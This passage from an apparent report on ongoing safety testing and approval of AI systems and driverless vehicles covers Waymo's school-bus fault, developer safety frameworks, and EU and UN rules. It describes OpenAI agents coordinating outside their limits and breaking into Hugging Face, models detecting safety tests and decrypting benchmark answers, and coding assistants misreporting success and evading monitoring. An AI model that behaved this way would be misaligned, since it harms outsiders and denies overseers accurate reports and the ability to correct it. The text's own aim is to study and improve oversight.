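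The agents' activity overloaded the service on 4 July. The people who led the response the next day either did not know what the earlier team had seen or did not grasp its significance. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' messages. Testing then resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first sighting, and OpenAI connected the two events a day later.

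The responders repaired the outage as a familiar kind of fault, a security weakness in one service, and missed a new class of hazard, in which separate agents coordinate outside the limits set for them. The later diagnosis found that 198 of the 898 test tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The test's designers had in effect assumed that an agent with an impossible task would eventually give up. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and monitoring, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned training run of this type.

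In another case, outside researchers reported on 4 September that they had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September it published six more incidents and a new process for employees to report problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

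OpenAI disclosed four more cases a month later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Most of the 19 cases published by then dated from May or June. A developer, regulator or customer who revised a threat model in August would therefore have lacked most of the relevant evidence.

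These disclosures are more informative than a clean test report because they show how behaviour during training and testing can harm outsiders before release. Other developers can check their own systems for the same patterns. But the published cases are only those that someone noticed and OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI's customer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work. Fortune (2026) also reports that written reasoning, an important signal for monitoring, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour in OpenAI's newer Astra model than before. In the same article, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues that voluntary disclosure has limits and that existing US transparency laws would not cover such incidents.

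### Risk categories that come and go

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and the safeguards that each level of danger requires. These lists are threat models for whole families of systems, and the developers themselves revise them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

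The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked risks from cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The April 2025 revision kept cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and added AI that improves itself. It moved nuclear and radiological threats and several forms of autonomy to a list for further research, and dropped persuasion. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would address manipulation through its terms of service, limits on political campaigning, and monitoring after release.

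The criteria are reasonable for deciding where to set a formal threshold, but they exclude any danger that nobody can yet measure, however serious. Harm from persuasion would probably build up over many conversations, so it fits the last criterion badly. Monitoring after release may suit such a danger better than a single test beforehand, provided someone is responsible for restoring the category if monitoring reveals harm.

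By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, citing its own research on how models manipulate people. It defined the category as the misuse of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. The two companies had access to much the same public evidence, so they differ mainly in what they think a framework is for. In October 2024, Anthropic had stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Reaching that level would instead lead to further evaluation, while a separate threshold covered the ability to do AI research.

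Competition can also change a framework. Fortune reports that under the 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The model would be no less dangerous, although the rival's release may make restraint less effective. Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to match legal requirements in California and the European Union. It warns that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A reader who learns that a model is below the threshold therefore needs to know which edition of which document set that threshold.

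### The public as test subjects

If developers learn from incidents, the people involved are in effect taking part in an experiment. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a child getting off a bus in Austin has not agreed to the risk and cannot withdraw. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company whether it had done so. The car that passed the bus on 12 January was driving during those hours. That month another Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, as Claims Journal reports.

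Waymo responded to the district by citing its overall record. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a spokesperson says its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. If that is right, keeping the cars off the road would put other pedestrians in more danger, and they haven't agreed to share the street with bad human drivers either. The five other vehicles that passed the bus in January support this point. But an average over all streets is weak evidence about how the cars behave around stopped school buses, and a benefit to pedestrians elsewhere does not address the parents' complaint about a specific, known fault.

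Another reply is that nobody can learn everything in advance. The Cruise estimate of one such collision in at least 10 million miles makes this hard to deny. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel accepts it and asks when society may introduce a technology whose risks are partly unknown. In a 2016 paper he proposed sixteen conditions. Among other things, there must be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, developers must expand gradually and be able to stop, the people affected must know about the experiment and have some influence on it, and especially vulnerable people must receive extra protection or not take part.

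By these conditions, the first violation in September 2025 is easier to defend than the later ones. Waymo did not know about the fault before then, and its fleet had driven many millions of miles. By the end of October it knew that its cars were passing school buses and why, but it kept them on the road while it installed the fix. It could have avoided bus routes for a few hours on school days, much as it later avoided flooded roads and freeways.

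## How repeated testing is organised

After Waymo corrected the software that let its cars drive past school buses, it had to find out whether the correction worked and whether it had broken anything else. This takes both old and new tests, and developers have to answer the same questions after each correction. They can organise this work as a loop of seven steps.

1. Keep a versioned test set. Each test has a date and a reason for being there, so a reader can tell which edition produced a result. The cost is mostly staff time, and a team separate from the designers should own the set.
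2. Run the set on every change. Computers can do this unattended. For a language model, 10,000 requests with 100 answers each make a million answers, or $10,000 at an assumed one cent per answer.
3. Search for new failures. This is often the dearest step. With KataGo, it took 18 times as much computation as the repairs. The developer's own testers should share the work with paid outsiders.
4. Repair the cause. Only the developer's engineers can do this, and the main cost is delay.
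5. Rerun everything, including tests with no obvious link to the repair. This regression test costs as much as the second step. Someone other than the author of the repair should read the results.
6. Attack the repaired system afresh, with attackers who can study the repair and adapt to it. Outsiders should do at least part of this, because the people who made the repair want it to hold.
7. Update the safety case. A safety engineer revises the claims, and a manager with the power to stop the service signs them. This takes days rather than months, but it is also the easiest step to postpone.

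A single failed attack in the sixth step is weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a repaired system still has a serious weakness of the old kind, and that a fresh attack finds such a weakness half the time when it is there. After one failed attack, the chance that the weakness remains is 67%. After three, it is 33%. The last figure assumes that the attacks are independent. Three teams that use the same method will tend to miss the same weaknesses, so their failed attacks are weaker evidence.

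### One round in a driving simulator

AdvSim, which alters the paths of nearby vehicles in recorded drives, is a good example of a single round. Researchers at Uber's former self-driving unit and the University of Toronto published it in 2021. The recorded drives served as the existing tests. A search program kept each altered path within the limits of what real vehicles can do and recalculated what the car's laser scanner would have detected. It then ran the driving software on the altered scene, scored how badly the car drove, and used the score to choose the next alteration. Collisions rose by 376%, to nearly five times the original number. Retraining on such scenes brought the collision rate down to 17.7% of cases.

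Retraining helped, but the software still crashed in more than one case in six. The search chose scenes for their difficulty, so this figure does not predict the crash rate on the road. A new search against the retrained software might push the rate up again, as retrained attackers did with KataGo. The search altered only the paths of other vehicles, so the round did not test fog or lost cargo. The developer would also have to rerun ordinary drives to learn whether the retrained car had become too timid, for example by braking for cars that were not going to cut in.

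### What starts a new round

| Trigger | What it catches | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow changes that nobody reported | With a six-month interval, a new weakness waits three months on average |
| Change to the system | Side effects of updates | Does not respond when only the outside world changes |
| Gain in capability | New dangerous skills | Someone has to run a test to notice the gain |
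| New attack | Weaknesses that others can already exploit | Depends on the finder telling the developer |
| Incident | Failures in real use | Somebody may already be hurt |

Retesting on a fixed schedule is usually the slowest of these, but it is the only one that works when nobody has noticed anything. A sensible scheme therefore uses it as a backup for the other four.

Anthropic found its original testing interval too short. Its first policy, from 2023, called for evaluations every three months. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished the latest set three days late and that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the interval to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its list of changes that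 the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

### Intervals at three developers

Under the July 2026 version of that policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly released model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones did. A new release does not automatically require a new report, but the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a riskier internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic itself concluding that the model is riskier, so a slow judgment delays the deadline.

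Anthropic does not have to do an extra analysis because of a new attack or incident alone, although it promises continual work against jailbreaks through red teams and rewards for people who report them. It must get outside review if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests it. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment publicly. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

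OpenAI ties more of its testing to releases. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promises to publish results with each frontier model, after an internal group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The newer Frontier Governance Framework adds scheduled reviews. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its model reports at least every six months, revises them after further training or riskier integrations, and assesses the framework itself every year.

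Gains in capability have the strongest consequences. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before release, and at "Critical" it also requires them during development. In August 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for stronger safeguards, so a capability trigger and an incident trigger applied at the same time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that further evaluations had confirmed the Critical level.

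*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. eWeek reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost directly to customers but expects longer waits between releases of autonomous agents. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Tests of whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended now belong to the internal-use stage, where the agents in the Hugging Face breach had caused harm.

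In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions call for regular evaluations but set no fixed interval. The company also reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

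Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved from testing at fixed intervals towards using judgment about when to test. This lets them put effort where the risk is, but it is much harder for an outsider to check whether a model is "significantly more capable" than whether a three-month deadline has passed.

### Tests by outside institutes

Government institutes provide some independent evidence. In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the safeguards. They found that known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases. Such tests need the developer's cooperation and usually have to fit into the short time between a model's completion and its launch.

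Testers need less permission once a model has been released, especially if anyone can download it. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, the most resistant of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. People had already been using the DeepSeek models for months, and nobody could withdraw the downloaded copies.

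### Fitting to the tests

Repeated testing can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a repair, all with a true failure rate of 5%, and runs each on the same 500 tests. By chance, the best version will fail about 3.2% of the tests on average. If the developer reports that score, it will show an improvement that does not exist. On 500 new tests, the same version would fail about 5%.

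The usual remedy is a sealed set of tests that the developer never sees. An outside assessor runs it and reports only a pass or a fail, because any further detail would help the developer fit the next version to the tests. Sealed sets still become less reliable over time, and tests of web research do so especially fast. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, leak into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its score measured something other than research skill, even though nobody had trained it on the answers.

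Repairs can also break behaviour that worked before. A change to how Waymo's cars predict traffic caused the school-bus fault, and the hardened KataGo network became weaker at ordinary play. Rerunning old tests catches such damage only if there are enough of them. If a repair raises the rate of wrong refusals from 2% to 3%, a developer needs to test about 3,800 requests before the repair and as many after it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 500 each time, the rise would usually be hard to distinguish from chance. Using the same requests both times reduces the number needed, because differences between requests then cancel out.

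### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the testing company Apollo Research, tracks the growth of this evaluation awareness across several models and gives a rate of 1–2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. Hobbhahn also reports that some models searched their files for the grading program. Chinese models went from near zero to close to American levels within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). The laboratory Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among other models (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

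*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 measurements of how six models acted when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six behaved worse in safety tests than when they faced similar decisions in real use. People mostly fear the opposite, that a model will behave well in tests and badly in use.

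The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was in a test, its results did not change significantly. Telling it the true objective shifted the results substantially, and telling it a false one shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. The gap was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, may push past a warning to finish the job.

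An assessor cannot assume that such tests are cautious, because another model may err in the other direction. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported OpenAI's view that a model may give evaluators the answers they expect. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) found this behaviour in an experiment that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that invites cheating. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

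peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. They are also compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line hints at the objective as well as announcing a test. If the pattern holds more widely, a certificate based on the 7% would understate the rate without the line almost fivefold.

To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic has an investigator examine the model's internal activity behind each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scores whether a sense of being tested shaped a real choice. It did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. This is a strong objection because, without the direction and size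 of the effect, a reader knows only that up to 43% of the transcripts might have turned out differently in real use.

### Remedies for test recognition

The most direct remedy is to build the test from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, uses recent conversations with an older model, with the users' identities removed. The developer keeps the beginning of each conversation, has the candidate model continue it, and checks the replies for misconduct before release. These conversations contain few signs of a test because they were not written as one. But even 100,000 of them without a failure would not rule out a rate of three failures per 100,000, which would produce many failures in a service with billions of messages. A new model may also attract uses that the old conversations do not contain.

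Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, but they can use public collections. OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not reveal the failures of current models because people's use of AI has changed so much.

Researchers can also suppress the model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. In the tests of Sonnet 4.5 that Hobbhahn discusses, weakening the features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. The increase in misbehaviour gives a rough measure of how much awareness had improved the original score. Hobbhahn warns that if developers train the awareness away, a model might stop mentioning the test while still recognising it, and testers would lose the signal.

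A third approach is to measure behaviour after release and compare it with behaviour in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming assistants. The assistant seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One assistant reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to directly track the difference between tests and real use.

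*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, points out that confirming a test is realistic requires data from real use. For a chat assistant with modest abilities, a developer can start with a limited release, compare real use with the test, and adjust. For a model that might do irreversible harm the first time it has the chance, this comparison would come too late, so the developer has to rely on restrictions that work even if the model behaves badly.

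### Systems that learn while people use them

The loop depends on having a fixed version to test. When a developer freezes a model, tests it and releases the same copy, the results apply to the model people use. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems whose weights keep changing in response to users, so that this no longer holds. In January 2026 such learning had not reached the leading models on a large scale, but it has clear commercial appeal, since a programming assistant that permanently remembers corrections is worth more than one that repeats its mistakes.

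The post follows an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, through six months of use. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it becomes better at exploiting those flaws. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to give way when people push back. The original test results for its skills and refusals are then out of date, even though nobody has attacked it. The learning may also overwrite its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

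One proposed answer is a limit on drift, with a new evaluation as soon as the model exceeds it. The inequality for changed conditions from earlier in this text has a close relative here. For each request, compare how likely the tested model and the current one are to give each kind of answer, and take the total variation distance between the two. If *d* is the average distance over all requests, then

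> harm rate now ≤ harm rate when tested + *d*.

If the tested rate is 0.1% and the drift limit is 0.4 percentage points, the current rate is at most 0.5%. If the model drifts by 0.01 percentage points a day, the developer can wait up to 40 days between full evaluations. The developer has to compare kinds of answer rather than exact words, because two harmless replies rarely match word for word. The limit offers little protection against attackers, because a model that has learned to obey one secret phrase has almost no average drift.

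Another proposal is for developers to log what a model learned and when, so that investigators can trace a failure to an update. Developers could also keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour fixed and let only the rest learn, although nobody yet knows how to separate the two reliably in a large network. Regulators could replace a single approval with constant access to the model's behaviour. Researchers might also check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived the latest updates. This could reveal decay before the model's behaviour changes, but the tools for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns are not yet mature.

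If a model learns from constant testing, it may learn to pass the tests rather than to be safe. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. The copy starts to go out of date immediately because the original keeps learning, but its results apply to a version with a known date. This makes them more useful than results from a model that changed during testing, which apply to no single version.

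Until these methods improve, the simplest safe arrangement for a vehicle such as the shuttle is to collect experience in service but do the learning off the vehicle. The operator then releases each new version only after it has been through the testing loop.

### Keeping a safety case current

Each round of testing produces results that someone has to fit into the safety case. A document of several hundred pages is hard to keep updated, so some researchers want to link each claim to live data. For example, the claim that the shuttle detects rain in time to stop could be linked to a weekly count of late detections. If the count exceeded its limit, the claim would lose its support, and so would every broader claim that depends on it.

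In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a standard record for such evidence, with six fields: the property, a description in words, the measure, the value, the evidence and the conditions of the test. The evidence field contains a digital fingerprint of the exact model tested, so a computer can detect when someone reuses an old result for a new version. Rules then combine the records as engineers assemble a system. In a prototype for a system that answers questions from documents, an automatic gate blocked any release that did not meet the policy.

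Two image classifiers that vote can be less robust together than either is alone, because different attacks may fool each one. If their robustness scores are 0.8 and 0.6, a system that answers only when both agree could be right in as few as 40% of cases. Zhao suggests the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate for this pair, but that may be too high.

A gate with a fixed threshold also encourages developers to retry until they pass. Suppose the policy requires a model to resist more than 95% of attacks, and each test uses 1,000 attacks. A model whose true rate is 94% will pass by luck about one time in twelve. If a developer submits ten slightly different versions of that model, each tested on a fresh set of attacks, the chance that at least one passes is better than even. The gate therefore needs a margin for chance and a record of failed attempts.

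Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide the work among three tools. Developers use a builder to create and update the safety case, government bodies or accredited assessors use a validator to check it, and a registry keeps the approved versions so that overseers can trace changes. The paper also describes two obstacles that no tool removes. First, there is no standard vocabulary, so two organisations can mean different things by a "robustness claim". Second, many companies build on a language model that another firm runs and may change without notice, so even a company that records all its own changes may not know that its safety case describes an outdated version of the model.

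Evidence from real operations is scarce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms. Many proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic conditions or over a long period. The mechanisms rarely connected signals from a running system to a responsible person and a record of compliance. As a result, a monitor may detect that a model has deteriorated while the safety case still cites the old result.

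Linking every live measure to the safety case can overwhelm the staff who respond to alarms. If there are 300 measures and each raises a false alarm on 1% of days, staff face an average of three false alarms a day. They may then loosen the limits until the alarms stop. It is better to link only the measures that could change a decision and keep the rest for investigations.

### When only the document changes

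Critics of continual assessment object that developers keep updating their documents without changing their decisions. Anthropic's policy gives this objection some support. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, much of this commitment has been a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. In a Risk Report, Anthropic may acknowledge that a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms and still support its release, partly because other companies' models pose similar risks. If this comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one responsible officer decide.

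thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of breaking promises on which people had based important decisions, and sees flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise its policy and had said so. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* takes a middle position. The research group thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will keep, and it values the new reports for their transparency. But it notes that they still rest largely on the company's own account, and fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

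The objection does not hold everywhere, since new findings changed OpenAI's actions. Its evaluations of Astra led to stronger safeguards and a large bill for monitoring. The FAA estimated 15 more crashes of the 737 MAX but did not ground the plane in response. Both had the information, but OpenAI had decided beforehand what a Critical rating would require, while the FAA was still weighing its options.

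A safety case can set out such decisions in advance, with an action, a deadline and a responsible person for each important claim. For the shuttle, the entry on rain might require service to stop on the day late detections exceed their limit, and to resume only after a named engineer from outside the operating company has signed the new test results.

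## How approvals are kept, changed and withdrawn in law

A legal condition of approval is harder for an operator to drop than its own promise to stop its shuttles when they detect rain too late. How much such a condition protects people depends on what the authority approved, how long the approval lasts, which changes reopen it, what the holder must report, and who can withdraw it.

### Security certificates

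Most governments that certify the security of computer products use the Common Criteria, an international standard from the 1990s. The maker of a smart card, for example, writes down the threats the card should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the functions that protect it. A licensed laboratory tests the card against this document and attacks it with the methods known at the time. A national body then issues a certificate for one version of the card in one configuration.

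National bodies now normally limit a certificate to five years. If the maker changes something minor in that time, it submits an analysis of the effects, and the national body extends the certificate to the new version. A major change requires a new evaluation. The maker can also ask the laboratory to attack an unchanged product with current methods. Minor changes do not require new attacks, so a product updated last month may have a valid certificate even though no laboratory has attacked it for four years.

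Frequent evaluation doesn't help much if every laboratory looks in the same places. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French laboratory NinjaLab extracted a secret key from a security token by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The flaw was in a code library from the chipmaker Infineon, and went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had independently had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been about 1 in 4,600.

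Under the Common Criteria, a maker can choose whether to have its procedures for handling newly found flaws evaluated. The European Union made such procedures compulsory in its own scheme, EUCC, which builds on the Common Criteria and has applied since February 2025. A certificate holder must monitor vulnerability reports from users and researchers. If a vulnerability may affect the certified product, the holder analyses whether attackers could exploit it, reports to the certification body and proposes a remedy. The certification body can then confirm the certificate, replace it with one of different scope, or withdraw it. It can also suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, which the national authority can extend to a total of one year.

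EUCC certificates normally last at most five years. They can cover the maker's procedure for issuing patches as well as the product itself, so that an urgent repair need not wait for a full evaluation. The safety case for the language model's misuse filter also covers how repairs are made.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum voted in June 2026 for two texts with a shared technical core. Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, where an authority assesses a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. It has no effect in a country until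 that country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start that process, and to give written reasons if it decides it cannot adopt the text.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so no authority can grant an approval under it. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the agreement's parties six months to object. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them object, which means at least a dozen of about sixty. This is unlikely, since the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom all support the text. Otherwise, the regulation will be adopted and take effect on the same day, around 30 January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave a January date, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave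 an earlier expected date, about a month after the June vote.

The rules depend mainly on an audited safety management system, a safety case and reports from service. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely on these more than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). This approach suits systems that meet conditions nobody can list in advance, but it makes the quality of an approval depend on the people who review the safety case.

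Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records. One lenient authority could therefore let vehicles onto the roads of every country that applies the regulation. The underlying 1958 agreement provides some protection. A country that finds that vehicles do not conform to their approval must inform the authority that granted it. That authority has to correct the problem and can withdraw the approval. If road safety is at risk, the country can also ban the vehicles from its territory until the problem is corrected.

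According to the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), the draft of the global template had three layers of reporting for events in service. Manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, file short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report periodically on wider trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, considers the reporting thresholds too low. It objects that "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing after a trivial bump that damages a sensor.

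Some of those reports would be of little use, but a rule limited to serious injuries and heavy damage would have missed all of Waymo's violations around school buses in Austin. To make the reports easier to interpret, Consumer Reports suggests that manufacturers state the miles driven, whether the vehicle had left its approved conditions, and whether a remote assistant was involved. An authority could then calculate rates and set the trivial cases aside.

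The European Commission is looking for signals that appear before a crash. In October 2026 it presented research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on a large set of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One measure, the distance to the vehicle in front, separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. This means that a randomly chosen crash would rank as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. The measure would still raise many false alarms, because normal driving is far more common than crashes.

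The treatment of software updates is still unsettled. UN regulations usually include a procedure for changes to an approved type, and *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) on driver assistance has a section on such changes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants small changes to a vehicle's operating domain to be possible without full recertification. The Netherlands has proposed a management system for AI, with rules on data, testing and change control, that would remove the need for a new approval with each model update.

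The Dutch proposal would make approvals depend heavily on audits, but the Alliance points out that the draft template did not specify how often audits take place. By comparison, under UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, the certificate for a manufacturer's management system is valid for at most three years. A fixed term like this would be a reasonable condition for avoiding repeated approvals.

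Delegates expect to revise the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments. British officials have already found requirements with no matching instructions for assessors. Japan has asked for a review of systems in which a single AI model does all the driving, since investigators may be unable to trace the cause of an accident. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, rightly describes the rules as the beginning of a framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

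### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

The EU already has its own binding rules, which supplied the figures for the hypothetical shuttle. The authority approves a type of automated driving system after reviewing the manufacturer's documents and carrying out tests. The approval normally lasts until production ends, new mandatory requirements supersede it or the authority withdraws it. A manufacturer that changes the approved type must tell the authority, which decides whether to extend the approval, with or without new tests, or to require a new one. Manufacturers must report safety-critical occurrences without delay, report within a month on certain problems they need to remedy, and send a general report every year.

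Until 2026, these rules also limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). If each vehicle runs twelve hours a day, 1,500 of them drive 6.6 million hours a year. At the ceiling of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would cause about two deaths in three years. If another 1,500 vehicles were added each year, the fleet would take between two and three years to drive the 30 million hours needed to check that ceiling. The limit thus kept the possible harm small while evidence accumulated, provided someone collected it and the software did not change too much in the meantime.

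The 2026 amendment begins to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. Their speed may not exceed 30 km/h, and the approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand extra test scenarios. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the operating conditions, such as a new ramp in a garage. That process would not cover unplanned changes, such as the arrival of fast unicycles, so an authority would have to learn of those from reports.

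Even after a driverless vehicle is approved, the European Commission leaves member states free to regulate how it circulates and how safely it operates in traffic and local transport. A national authority can therefore stop a shuttle service on a particular street without first proving that the type approval was wrong.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, largely excludes road vehicles; vehicle rules cover them instead. The Act's strictest requirements for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and others are tools for listed sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness.

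Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For most of the listed uses, the developer does this alone and signs a declaration. An independent notified body takes part in assessing some biometric systems and many regulated products. Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for products, and the body can renew it after a new assessment. A developer's own declaration has no such limit, so systems assessed only by their developers have no fixed date for reassessment.

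A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the developer determined in advance and documented do not count. Changes in the outside world do not count either, even if they make the system less accurate, as when applicants to a job start writing their letters with AI and a recruitment tool judges them less well.

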